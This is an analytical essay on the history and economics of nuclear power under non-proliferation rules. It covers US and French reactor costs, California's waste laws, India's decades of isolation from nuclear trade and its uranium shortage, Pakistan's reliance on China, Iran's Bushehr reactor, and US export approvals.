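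For the longer period from 1976 to 2017, the researchers attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. They attribute another 30% to research and design changes, some of which were also for safety, and the rest to worsening performance that no regulation had directly required. These shares are rough, and they may not apply to the rest of the plant, since the containment building's direct cost was only 3 or 4% of the total.

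Eash-Gates and colleagues name no non-proliferation rule among the causes. But they studied American costs, and American reactors don't face compulsory IAEA inspection, so their study could hardly have shown what inspection costs.

In a 2016 study summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in many other countries, and fell continuously in South Korea, and they concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

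In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out that the original study leaves out interest, which is a large part of what a slow project costs, and so hides much of the cost of delay. They also say that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and other construction costs, and that the early demonstration reactors are too small and too different from modern ones to be a useful guide to their costs. In their reading, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s, and the South Korean exception rests on unaudited figures from the country's own utility. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with overruns against estimates.

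Overnight costs exclude the interest that investors have to pay, as critics rightly point out, but they are still useful for judging whether the plants themselves became more expensive to build. Both sides agree that US plants did, and neither lists non-proliferation rules as a cause.

The seven countries also provide rough evidence on whether non-proliferation rules made reactors more expensive to build. Costs rose fastest in the United States, which faced no compulsory inspection and had its own enrichment plants. South Korea reported falling costs, even though it accepted inspection of all its nuclear material and gave up reprocessing under American pressure. If the rules were a major part of reactor costs, one would expect something closer to the opposite. The comparison makes a large effect on construction costs hard to believe, but it does not settle the matter, because too much else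 differed between the two countries. South Korea imported large, proven designs, and a single utility built and ran its reactors.

In the same seven countries, reactor costs changed from falling to rising during the late 1960s and 1970s, according to *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017). Governments negotiated and joined the treaty at roughly the same time, but it imposed no new requirements on construction sites in the United States, where costs rose most. Bigger reactors, unfinished designs and stricter safety reviews all affected those sites directly.

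### France kept building, then stopped

France looks like an ideal contrast because it stayed outside the treaty until 1992 and built one of the largest nuclear fleets in the world while American orders disappeared. After the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France ordered five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s and eventually built 58 of one general type, the pressurised water reactor. They supplied close to 80% of its electricity.

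*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) attributes this success to French institutions. A small group of state engineers ran the ministries, the atomic energy commission and the national utility, EDF. They agreed on a standard design, ordered it in batches and saved improvements for the next batch. Construction took 76 months on average, compared with 108 in a sample of American reactors. Public opposition grew in the mid-1970s but never influenced policy much.

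But France is a poor test of the treaty's effect. It was a nuclear-weapon state, so joining would not have exposed it to compulsory inspection. It also enriched and reprocessed its own fuel and sold reactors abroad. Its government had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. France also had little coal or oil, which gave it a stronger reason than the United States to keep building reactors through the 1970s.

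Belgium and Sweden had no nuclear weapons, joined the treaty and accepted full inspection. By 1990 Belgium got about 60% of its electricity from reactors and Sweden nearly half, compared with 19% in the United States. Inspection therefore didn't prevent a determined country from building a large nuclear industry.

The French programme also slowed for ordinary commercial reasons, even though France could do as it liked with plutonium and had a plan for its used fuel. Planners in 1973 had expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. By the early 1980s EDF was deep in debt and had far more reactors under way than it needed. The government cut orders to about two a year, and France ordered only two more reactors after 1986.

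French costs rose too. EDF didn't publish the cost of individual reactors, so Grubler (2012) estimated them in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*. He took official figures for total construction spending in each year and divided them among the reactors using building dates and typical spending patterns. The first batch cost about 4,900 francs per kilowatt in 1998 money, and the last large batch about 8,400. The final four reactors, of a new French design, averaged 13,300, or 11,000 without the most expensive one. They also took twice as long to build as the first batch.

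*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, a later study, used cost data published by the French state auditor in 2012 and found a smaller increase. It also found that builders got better at building reactors of the same size and type as they repeated them. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler distrust the auditor's figures, but even the lower estimates show that later, larger French reactors cost more.

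Grubler blames bigger reactors, slower schedules after 1981 and, above all, the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one. That decision may be linked to non-proliferation policy. France built its early reactors under licence from Westinghouse and at first needed American government approval to export them. Officials gave easier exports as one reason for developing a French design. If that was a real reason, American export control helped make some French reactors more expensive. This is the most direct link in these studies between a non-proliferation rule and construction costs, but it appears in a footnote that doesn't estimate the added cost.

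Grubler doubts the official explanation and thinks France's atomic energy commission mainly wanted to regain its position as the country's leading reactor developer. The change didn't bring the promised exports, either. All nine reactors that France sold abroad were of the original licensed type.

### Reactors and bombs in the public mind

Construction accounts would not show an effect that worked through public opinion. Many people first heard of nuclear energy when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Retro Report's documentary *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears, but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* describes the postwar effort to promote atomic energy as a force for good. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the opposition of later decades suggests that nuclear power never fully separated from its military side.

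Non-proliferation policy may have strengthened the public's association of nuclear power with nuclear weapons. When two successive US presidents warned that fuel from power stations could end up in bombs, they gave opponents of reactors a respectable argument. Some of the largest protests in Europe were at plants that would use or make plutonium. Tens of thousands marched against the Superphénix breeder reactor in July 1977, and one protester died. But protests at Brokdorf, the site of an ordinary reactor in West Germany, were at least as large, and people there worried about accidents and radiation as well as weapons.

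American voters still rejected severe limits on nuclear power in 1976. Californians defeated Proposition 15, which would have imposed such limits, by about two to one, and voters in six other states defeated similar measures that November. Reactor orders had already collapsed by then, so public fear of any kind is a doubtful explanation for the collapse, though it probably made a recovery less likely.

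It is also unclear whether the treaty turned public opinion for or against nuclear power. Nuclear weapons had already created the fear before the treaty existed. If the treaty kept some countries from building bombs, it may have spared the nuclear industry further public alarm. India's explosion of a device made with a civilian research reactor hurt the industry, and several more such explosions would surely have hurt it more.

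### Used fuel without a destination

The clearest indirect effect of non-proliferation policy came through used fuel. American designers gave reactors small storage pools because they assumed the fuel would soon be sent for reprocessing. When reprocessing did not become available, the pools began to fill. By the early 1980s about 8,000 tonnes of used fuel had accumulated, and officials repeatedly warned Congress that some reactors might have to close. These details come from a 1983 Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. According to a 1982 congressional report quoted in the opinion, no reactor had yet shut down for lack of storage, largely because utilities had found room for more fuel.

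The federal government didn't stop licensing reactors over nuclear waste. In 1977 an environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop until there was a proven way to dispose of the waste, and the commission refused.

In June 1976, just before the vote on Proposition 15, California's legislature passed a package of laws milder than the proposition. One barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a technology for permanent waste disposal. Another barred any new plant "requiring the reprocessing of fuel rods" (LegalFix, *Section 25524.1*, 2019) until the government had approved a way to reprocess fuel. The laws exempted four reactors already under construction. Legislators described the problem as mainly economic. They said that with no approved place to send waste, a "clog" in the fuel cycle could make reactors expensive or force them to close.

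Ford and Carter can't have caused these laws, which came four months before Ford's announcement. But Carter's policy made the reprocessing condition impossible to meet. Within weeks, Harris (1977), in *Legislative imperatives for California*, told the state's energy commission that it should be able to license reactors without waiting for a decision on reprocessing. Otherwise, he argued, California would be undermining the American effort to discourage reprocessing abroad. Three California utilities asked the commission to reconsider its finding that neither condition had been met. It refused in March 1978, as Ryan (1978) reported to federal regulators in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*.

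The same year, San Diego's utility abandoned Sundesert, a planned two-reactor plant in the California desert, after the state declined to exempt it from the laws. Sundesert is about the closest American example of a reactor project lost because of non-proliferation policy. A federal trial court later found that the laws had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that utilities would revive their plans if the laws were struck down.

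Even so, Carter probably couldn't have saved Sundesert by allowing reprocessing. The separate condition on permanent disposal would still have blocked the plant, since the United States had no repository. The utilities were also less eager to build than the trial court believed. They later told the Supreme Court in a filing that they would not try to build reactors in California again unless the courts also struck down most of the state's general rules for approving power plants.

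The Supreme Court upheld the disposal law in 1983, ruling that a state may reject reactors for economic reasons. The ban made little visible difference for the rest of the twentieth century, because utilities ordered no reactors in states without such a law either. It is still in force, as the Independent Institute (2026), a think tank that wants it repealed, noted, and it may matter more now that companies want to build reactors again.

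## From 1974: countries cut off from nuclear trade

If non-proliferation rules slowed nuclear energy anywhere, they should have done so in countries that most exporters refused to supply. India is the best case because it never joined the treaty, lost most of its foreign suppliers after its 1974 nuclear test, and kept trying to build reactors for the 34 years until the Nuclear Suppliers Group let trade resume. Pakistan and Iran also lost the suppliers of their first power reactors, though for different reasons.

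### India's first reactors

India has modest deposits of uranium and very large ones of thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fuel. In the 1950s the physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, drew up a plan to use both. Heavy-water reactors would burn natural uranium, breeder reactors would run on plutonium extracted from the heavy-water reactors' used fuel, and later reactors would use thorium. India therefore wanted reprocessing and breeders two decades before other countries cut off nuclear trade with it.

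The American company General Electric began building India's first two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, in 1964, and they entered service in October 1969. They needed enriched uranium, which the United States had agreed to supply for thirty years. Canada helped India build two 220-megawatt heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan. The first took from 1964 to December 1973, according to the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a parliamentary inquiry into the nuclear programme's slow growth. So heavy-water construction in India was slow even with foreign help.

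Canada suspended that help five months later and ended it for good in 1976. It stopped sending equipment and design information for the second Rajasthan reactor, which was still under construction. The Soviet Union sold India some of the heavy water it needed, on condition that the IAEA could inspect how India used it. The second reactor entered service in 1981, fourteen years after work on it began.

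The first reactor developed a leak in the shield at one end of its core. Indian engineers sealed the leak themselves, but the reactor could then run at only about 100 of its 220 megawatts, the minister responsible told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament (*Target for Atomic Energy Generation*, 1991). The operators shut it down in 2004 and have not restarted it. Canadian engineers might have repaired it better, but there is no way to know.

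The United States took longer to withdraw. India refused the full inspection that the Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required. In 1980 President Carter overruled his own regulators to send more fuel to Tarapur, and in 1982 the United States let France take over the supply. China and Russia later sold India fuel for the plant. Tarapur's operators sometimes ran it below full power to save fuel, but it kept running, so losing the American supplier probably reduced India's electricity output only slightly.

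### Building without suppliers

The Canadian design suited a country that could not import much. It burns natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. Its fuel sits in hundreds of narrow pressure tubes instead of a huge steel vessel of a kind that few firms could forge. India already had the basic design, but it lacked heavy water and experience in making large nuclear components.

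Ordinary water contains only traces of heavy water, and separating it takes a large chemical plant. India opened six such plants between 1977 and 1991. The early ones produced too little, but by the 2000s the country had a surplus. *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, found that the cost of a kilogram of heavy water fell from 15,662 rupees in 1997–98 to 12,419 in 2006–07, while prices in general rose by 43%.

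Reactors came more slowly. Two at Madras, approved in 1967 and 1971, had nearly 90% Indian content and entered service in 1984 and 1986. Two at Narora, approved in 1974, entered service in 1991 and 1992. After that, builders got faster. The time from the pressure test of a reactor's cooling system to commercial operation fell from 854 days for the second reactor at Kakrapar, finished in 1995, to 161 days for the fourth in Rajasthan, finished in 2000. The next pair at Tarapur, 540 megawatts each, entered service in 2005 and 2006, roughly on schedule.

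Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the US Senate in 2008 that sanctions had slowed nuclear energy in India but made the country self-sufficient and a world leader in fast reactors. He was right about heavy-water reactors, but his praise for the fast reactors now seems overstated. India had hoped to start building a 500-megawatt prototype fast breeder reactor by early 2002. In 2012 the government expected to finish it in September 2014, but the reactor did not sustain a chain reaction until April 2026.

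Self-sufficiency also kept India's reactors small. South Korea bought a Canadian heavy-water reactor of more than 600 megawatts in the 1970s and had it running by 1983. India had nothing above 220 megawatts until 2005. (Small reactors did have one advantage in the 1970s and 1980s, when India's regional grids would have struggled to cope with the sudden loss of a large one.)

### Forty years of missed targets

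India's planners set ambitious targets before and after the country lost its suppliers. The figures below come mainly from the parliamentary inquiry, the state auditor and government answers to parliament, including those from the Department of Atomic Energy (2024), which runs the programme.

| Target date | Year set | Planned megawatts | Actual megawatts | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1970 | 2,700 | about 640 | 24% |
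| 2000 | 1984 | 10,000 | 2,720 | 27% |
| March 2007 | 2001 | 4,020 | 3,900 | 97% |
| March 2012 | 2001 | 9,935 | 4,780 | 48% |
| 2020 | 1997 | 20,000 | 6,780 | 34% |

The planners of 1984 had already worked without Western suppliers for ten years and should have allowed for the trade ban in their targets, so the ban as a whole should not be blamed for these shortfalls. India nearly met only one target, the one for 2007, which covered reactors that were already under construction or close to it.

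Officials gave parliament a simpler reason for missing the 2000 target, a lack of money. For the five-year plan that began in 1992, the Department of Atomic Energy wanted to spend 15,125 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) and got approval for 4,261 crore, or 28%, according to its *Power Production* (1999). In *Thwarted nuclear ambitions*, a magazine article from about that time, Ramachandran also blames the gap between the government's policy and its funding.

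Two years later the department gave the parliamentary inquiry a longer list of reasons. It still mentioned money, but put more emphasis on foreign export controls, which had forced it to develop designs, tools and manufacturing methods at home. An agency that has missed its targets has a motive to blame foreigners or the finance ministry, so neither account deserves complete trust.

Both explanations may be partly true, because a foreign supplier often brings a loan, while an isolated country has to find all the money itself. In 2001, for example, India's government approved two Russian reactors at Kudankulam for 13,171 crore rupees, and Russian credit was to cover half.

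Kudankulam also shows that India's isolation was never complete. Until 1992 the supplier group's guidelines allowed sales to a country that refused full inspection, and in November 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build the two reactors. The Soviet Union then collapsed, which explains most of the delay that followed better than any export rule does. Russia and India signed revised terms in June 1998, a month after India had tested five more nuclear devices, and construction began in 2002.

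### The uranium shortage

The trade ban did its clearest damage in the 2000s, when India didn't have enough fuel for its finished reactors. Between 2002–03 and 2007–08, the capacity of its heavy-water reactors grew by half, but their output fell from 16.8 to 14.4 terawatt-hours. Their capacity factor, which is actual output as a share of the maximum, fell every year, from 80% to 50%. The auditor estimated the lost electricity at 21.8 terawatt-hours, worth 5,986 crore rupees, or about $1.4 billion at the time.

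The auditor blamed the uranium shortage on the department, not on foreign suppliers. India had identified enough uranium to run 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors for forty years, though only about two-thirds of it was economic to mine. In 2000 and 2001, committees had warned of a shortage, but the department still sought approval for four more reactors without telling the cabinet clearly that they might lack fuel. Mills could not keep up with the mines, and 93,472 tonnes of ore were waiting for processing in March 2007.

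In reply, the department said that uranium had piled up until the early 1990s because reactors were late and ran badly. Auditors had complained about the cost of holding it, which helped persuade officials to close new mining projects. Later, local opposition, land disputes and environmental permits delayed replacements. The department also said it had kept building reactors so that its engineers would not leave while India could not buy technology abroad. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis, 2007), a study for an American government laboratory, adds that India's weapons programme was competing for the same uranium.

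So bad planning at home caused the shortage, but a country with normal trade would have solved it with a purchase order. A tonne of natural uranium yields roughly 49 million kilowatt-hours in an Indian heavy-water reactor:

21,845 million kWh ÷ 49 million kWh per tonne ≈ 450 tonnes

Even at the record 2007 price of about $385 a kilogram, that much uranium would have cost around $175 million, an eighth of the value of the lost electricity. Most of the shortage came before or after that peak, when uranium was cheaper.

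Comparing reactors in India under the same operator provides good evidence that fuel was the main limit on their output. In 2008–09 the two old American reactors at Tarapur, which used imported fuel, ran at 72% and 96% of capacity. The eleven reactors short of Indian uranium ran at between 23% and 68%, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Non-Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2009). "We need uranium very badly," Shreyans Kumar Jain, the head of the state nuclear company, said in India Environment Portal's *SOS on uranium fuel supply*. He called for India to complete its nuclear agreement with the United States at once.

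### The agreement and the waiver

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had announced that agreement in July 2005. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones permanently. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India. India did not have to join the treaty or give up its weapons, and it could choose which reactors to keep closed to inspectors.

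The deal needed changes to several sets of rules. Congress passed a law in 2006 exempting India from the requirement for full inspection, and the two governments finished negotiating their 123 agreement in July 2007. Communist parties in India then withdrew their support for the government, which survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement in August. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which takes decisions by consensus, waived its own requirement for full inspection. France signed an agreement with India later that month, before the Americans finished theirs.

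Critics complained that the waiver rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. Supporters answered that it brought more reactors under inspection and that India had not passed its technology to others. The waiver is unusually helpful for measuring the trade ban's effect, because it removed most of the ban at a known date and left much else about the Indian programme unchanged.

Fuel arrived quickly. Early contracts included 300 tonnes of uranium from France's Areva, 2,000 tonnes from Russia and 2,100 tonnes from Kazakhstan, according to the Department of Atomic Energy. Output between April and September 2010 was 23% higher than a year earlier, and the operator credited imports and better supplies from Indian mines (World Nuclear News' *Uranium imports boost Indian reactor output*). By 2012 the nine working reactors on imported fuel were running at full rated capacity. The ten on Indian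 uranium were still short, though the Department of Atomic Energy's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012) shows most of them improving.

India imported 18,843 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25. Reactors using imported fuel produced 3.7 terawatt-hours in 2009–10 and 39.2 in 2024–25, according to a table in the Department of Atomic Energy's *परमाणु ऊर्जा उत्पादन* (2026), a government answer in Hindi. Canada, the first country to cut India off, has become one of its main suppliers. In July 2026 Australia settled the last arrangements for long-term uranium exports to India, according to the Press Information Bureau.

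India's total nuclear output rose from 17.0 terawatt-hours in 2007–08 to 56.7 in 2024–25. Capacity roughly doubled in that time, and the average capacity factor rose from about 48% to 80%, so each megawatt produced about two-thirds more electricity. Trade may not explain all of the increase, since Indian mining also improved and newer reactors may have been better. But the reactors with imported fuel recovered first, which fits the view that trade caused much of the increase.

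The waiver helped construction by letting India import fuel for reactors of its own design. India has added 4,760 megawatts of nuclear capacity since 2007–08. Six reactors of Indian design account for 2,760 megawatts, and five of them run on imported uranium, including three of 700 megawatts each. The other 2,000 megawatts come from two Russian reactors under the 1988 agreement. No reactor that India first ordered from abroad after the waiver is running yet.

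### Why foreign reactors still came slowly

The Department of Atomic Energy's *India-US Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2025) lists new reactors among the possibilities the deal opened. In 2010 officials hoped for 63,000 megawatts by 2032. The government planned large French reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, and American ones at Kovvada, on the east coast. Neither project has a construction contract.

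One reason is a law on accident damages that parliament passed in 2010. In most countries the company operating a reactor pays for any accident, and victims can't sue the manufacturer. Indian lawmakers remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people and left victims with little compensation. Their law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment was at fault, and another clause left suppliers open to claims under other laws. In *भारत-अमेरिका परमाणु समझौते का प्रभाव* (2026), a Hindi answer on the effects of the 2008 deal, the Department of Atomic Energy admits that these clauses delayed the contracts for Jaitapur and Kovvada.

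The law can't be the whole explanation, because Russia accepted it. Four more Russian reactors are under construction at Kudankulam, two of them since 2017. Perhaps a state-owned supplier could take a risk that private American firms would not.

The French and American designs were also expensive. The first French reactors of the type planned for Jaitapur ran years late and far over budget in Finland and France, and Westinghouse, the American supplier, went bankrupt in 2017 after similar delays and overruns in the United States. Land was also hard to get. Villagers protested at Jaitapur, where police shot a man dead in 2011. The American project moved to Kovvada after its developers failed to get land in Gujarat, and West Bengal refused to host Russian reactors.

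Even at Kudankulam, the first two reactors missed their completion date of December 2008, initially because Russian equipment arrived in the wrong order. Protesters then held up work from September 2011 to March 2012. India's nuclear output reached only 67% of its target for 2007–12 and 76% for 2012–17. Electricity Forum's *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track* attributes these shortfalls to the fuel shortage and construction delays.

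Parliament replaced the liability law in December 2025. The new SHANTI Act brings suppliers' liability into line with international practice and lets private companies into the industry. The *Policy Economic Report* (2025) of FIPI, an Indian petroleum industry body, explains that the act also sets different liability caps for different operators so that smaller investors can take part. In March 2026 officials were still discussing a viable proposal for Kovvada with their American partners.

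In August 2026 India had 24 working reactors with a total capacity of 8,780 megawatts and was building nine more with 7,500 megawatts, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). The government expects about 22,000 megawatts by 2031–32 and wants 100,000 by 2047. Eight of the working reactors remain closed to the IAEA and depend on Indian uranium, according to CAPSS (2026), a defence think tank in New Delhi. In October 2026 engineers began site studies for two more Indian-designed reactors at Kakrapar (World Nuclear News, *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects*, 2026).

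### How much of the shortfall denial explains

China gives a rough idea of what India would have built with normal trade. Like India, it was a poor, populous country that relied on coal and had nuclear weapons, but foreign suppliers would sell it reactors. At the end of 2000, China had three reactors with a total capacity of 2,167 megawatts, slightly less than India's. Two were French. Eight more were under construction, six of them French, Canadian or Russian.

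Suppose India could have imported reactors at China's pace. By 2000 it would have had two more, or about 1,900 megawatts. By 2020 it would also have had the next six, or about 5,200 megawatts, although it did get 2,000 of those from Russia. Suppose too that foreign parts and advice would have cut a quarter from the cost of the eight small reactors India finished between 1991 and 2000, and that India would have spent the savings on more of them. That adds about 590 megawatts. The share of each shortfall that denial explains is then:

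2000: (1,900 + 590) ÷ (10,000 − 2,720) ≈ 34%

2020: (1,900 + 5,200 − 2,000 + 590) ÷ (20,000 − 6,780) ≈ 43%

These figures are probably too high, because China's economy grew faster than India's and its government found the money for reactors more easily. If India could not have borrowed or spent any more than it did, only the 590 megawatts remain, which is 8% of the shortfall in 2000 and 4% in 2020. A fifth to a quarter of the shortfall seems a reasonable guess for both dates, but the assumptions are loose and the share could be much lower or higher. Lack of money, slow construction, and unrealistic targets explain most of the rest.

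The electricity that India lost to fuel shortages is easier to estimate. Official figures for 2003 to 2012 add up to about 45 terawatt-hours, more than two and a half years of nuclear output at the 2007–08 rate. This total is approximate because the figures assume that well-fuelled reactors would have run at anywhere from 68.5% to 85% of capacity. Open trade would have prevented nearly all of this loss.

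The worldwide effect was small. Even the higher estimate for 2020 is about 5,700 megawatts, or 1.5% of today's global nuclear capacity.

### Pakistan's long wait for China

Pakistan's first power reactor, a small Canadian heavy-water plant near Karachi, entered service in 1972. Canada tightened its terms for every customer after India's test. In December 1976 it stopped supplying Pakistan with fuel, heavy water and spare parts, because Pakistan would neither join the treaty nor accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. The IAEA was already inspecting the reactor, and Pakistan had not tested a bomb.

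Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves by 1980 and kept the reactor running until 2021. This was a considerable technical achievement, but the plant operated far below capacity for much of its life, and one 125-megawatt reactor could meet little of the electricity demand of a country Pakistan's size.

Pakistan could not buy a second power reactor for years. France agreed in 1990 to sell it a 900-megawatt reactor but never delivered it. China supplied a 300-megawatt reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, which entered commercial service in September 2000, 28 years after Pakistan's first. The two reactors together generated about 1.65% of Pakistan's electricity that year, according to the Standing Committee on Energy.

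China has since built three more reactors at Chashma and two 1,100-megawatt reactors near Karachi, mostly with Chinese loans. It began building another at Chashma at the end of 2024. Pakistan's six working reactors now supply roughly a sixth of its electricity. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules forbid such sales. China has argued that an older agreement with Pakistan covers the sales, but other members dispute this.

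Suppliers' refusal to trade with Pakistan probably delayed its nuclear growth by a decade or two. The delay is hard to estimate more exactly because Pakistan was also short of money, and China had no power reactor of its own until 1991. Once China was willing to sell and lend, other countries' refusal made little difference to the number of reactors Pakistan could build.

### Bushehr, 1975 to 2011

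Iran had joined the treaty and accepted inspections by 1975, when the West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each near Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. The company expected to finish them in the early 1980s. During the revolution of 1979, Iran stopped paying, and the company stopped work and then ended the contract. The first reactor was more than three-quarters complete. Iran's new rulers at first had little interest in it. Iraq invaded in 1980 and bombed the site several times between 1984 and 1988.

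After the war Iran wanted to finish the plant, but non-proliferation policy became the main obstacle. Under American pressure, West Germany refused to let Kraftwerk Union return or to release equipment that Iran had already paid for. When Iran looked for other suppliers in Europe and South America, Washington discouraged them too. Iran was a treaty member and the IAEA had not yet found it in breach of its obligations, but suppliers still distrusted it.

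Russia agreed to complete the first reactor in January 1995. Its engineers had to fit a Russian reactor into a German building and work out which of thousands of ageing German parts they could still use. In 1998 Ukraine, again under American pressure, dropped a contract to supply the turbine. Payment disputes, and Russian caution after the discovery of Iran's enrichment programme, caused further delays. The UN sanctions of 2006 exempted light-water reactors and their fuel, so they did not cause the delays. The reactor began supplying the grid in September 2011.

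Iran therefore got one of the two German reactors about thirty years late and never got the other. Revolution and war account for nine of those years, from 1979 to 1988. Suppliers' refusals account for most of the next seven. Russia then took more than sixteen years to do work that might have taken seven on a new site, and politics explains only some of the extra time. Non-proliferation policy perhaps caused a third of the total delay, though with more funding for the Iranian project, the Russian phase might have been shorter and that share different.

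### What exclusion can't measure

India and Pakistan lost their suppliers while they were outside the treaty, and Iran lost some because exporters did not trust its promises. Their experience shows the harm of being shut out of nuclear trade, which countries that joined the treaty and kept their suppliers avoided. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975, bought reactors from the United States, Canada and France, and had about five times India's nuclear capacity in 2000.

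India could probably have kept its suppliers too if it had signed the treaty and given up its explosives programme. Its weapons work also took uranium and engineers away from power reactors, so the effects of the trade ban are hard to separate from those of India's own choices.

The treaty also did not cause all of the damage. Canada cut India off in response to the 1974 test, and would surely have done so without any treaty. But Congress might not have demanded full inspection in the American law of 1978 if the treaty had not made it normal. Even so, the exporters could drop that requirement without changing the treaty, as they did for India in 2008.

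## 1992 to 2026: conditions on reactor sales and on enrichment

### One condition for every buyer

The rule that exporters waived for India in 2008, which required buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, dated only from 1992. The United States had required these safeguards since 1978, as had Canada and Australia, and their companies complained of losing business to exporters that required inspection of only the imported items. West Germany adopted the stricter policy in 1990, and Britain and France followed in 1991.

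In April 1992 the whole group made full-scope safeguards a condition of selling reactors, fuel and specialised equipment to any country outside the five nuclear-weapon states. According to Maletta and colleagues, members also agreed on a list of dual-use goods to control and began telling one another when they refused an export. They were responding to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. But Iraq had already accepted full-scope safeguards, so only the dual-use list addressed what had gone wrong there.

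The new condition affected few countries. Argentina and Brazil had agreed in 1991 to open their whole programmes to inspectors, and South Africa joined the treaty that year. That left mainly India, Pakistan and Israel. Israel has never built a power reactor. Pakistan could still buy from China, and India kept its Russian contract. Any reactors that the 1992 rule prevented would have been mostly in India.

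The NPT contributed more to this rule than to the supplier rules of the 1970s, because well over a hundred governments had already accepted full inspection by joining the treaty.

### Getting a reactor out of the United States

The supplier group's 48 members license exports themselves, each applying the group's guidelines through its own laws. An American company faces more layers of approval than most of its rivals.

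The first condition is a 123 agreement, in which the customer's government promises not to use American material or equipment in any explosive, and to get American consent before enriching, reprocessing or passing on what it receives. In early 2025 the United States had 25 of these agreements, covering 49 countries, Euratom and the IAEA. The president sends each new agreement to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk, and it takes effect after 90 days unless Congress blocks it. The count stops during long recesses, so the wait can be much longer than 90 days. Because the president can veto a vote to block, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers (Al-Monitor, 2026).

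A second approval covers know-how, such as designs, training and engineering advice. It is called a Part 810 authorisation, after the section of the federal regulations that requires it. Companies have general permission to share most reactor know-how with several dozen approved countries. For other countries, they need a specific authorisation from the energy secretary, with the State Department's agreement. Getting one commonly took a year or more in the 2000s and early 2010s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then licenses the export of the reactor and its fuel, and the Commerce Department licenses much of the remaining equipment.

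The 123 agreement can take the longest, as these examples show.

| Country | Talks began | Signed | In force | Terms on enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2008 | May 2009 | December 2009 | Renounced |
| Vietnam | 2010 | May 2014 | October 2014 | States an intention to buy fuel abroad |
| South Korea (renewal) | 2010 | June 2015 | November 2015 | Needs American consent for American-supplied uranium |
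| Philippines | 2022 | November 2023 | July 2024 | Needs American consent for American-supplied uranium |
| Saudi Arabia | More than a decade before signing | July 2026 | Expected December 2026 | Possible after a two-year study |

The Emirates and the Philippines finished the procedure in under two years, so it need not be slow. Talks drag on when the two governments disagree about enrichment, reprocessing or inspection.

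A country new to nuclear power usually needs 10 to 15 years to go from first plans to electricity. It has to write safety laws, train staff, study sites and find money, and a one-year wait for an authorisation can overlap with this work. A ten-year dispute over enrichment is more likely to delay the reactor, provided the customer wouldn't buy from another supplier.

### Russian credit and the Korean bid

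Turkey, Hungary and Egypt all had a 123 agreement in force when they chose reactors from Russia, the largest exporter, in 2010, 2014 and 2015 (Hungary through Euratom). These cases count against American nuclear companies' long-standing argument that the American rules send customers to their competitors. If the argument were right, most of the countries that chose Russia should have lacked a 123 agreement.

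Russia offered countries financing for reactors. It agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion, about 85% of the cost of four reactors, and Hungary up to €10 billion. In Turkey, the Russian state company Rosatom agreed to pay for, own and run four reactors, and to recover its costs by selling the electricity. Rosatom also supplies fuel, trains operators and in some cases takes back the used fuel.

American companies could not offer comparable financing. Between 2015 and 2019 the US Export-Import Bank had too few board members to approve large loans, and the government's development lender did not finance nuclear projects until 2020. A faster export licence would not have made up for the lack of $25 billion in financing.

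The Emirates' purchase is an even better test, because an American company bid and lost. In 2009 a South Korean group led by the state utility KEPCO competed against a French group and the American-Japanese company GE Hitachi. The Koreans won on 27 December with a price of about $20 billion for four reactors:

$20 billion ÷ 5.6 million kilowatts ≈ $3,600 per kilowatt

The French bid was reportedly far higher. The Emirates' 123 agreement with the United States had come into force ten days earlier, so GE Hitachi didn't lose for lack of one. The Koreans needed the agreement too, because their reactor descends from an American design and the American company Westinghouse supplied parts and services. Work on the first reactor began in 2012, and all four were running commercially by September 2024.

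American control over Korean technology caused more trouble in 2022, when Westinghouse sued Korea's nuclear operator, arguing that it could not offer its reactor to the Czech Republic and other countries without authorisation under Part 810, an American export rule. A court dismissed the case in 2023 because only the government can enforce that rule. The companies settled in January 2025, and the Czechs signed a contract for two Korean reactors in June. Westinghouse had used the rule as leverage in a commercial dispute, which probably did the Korean company some harm but did not prevent the Czech sale.

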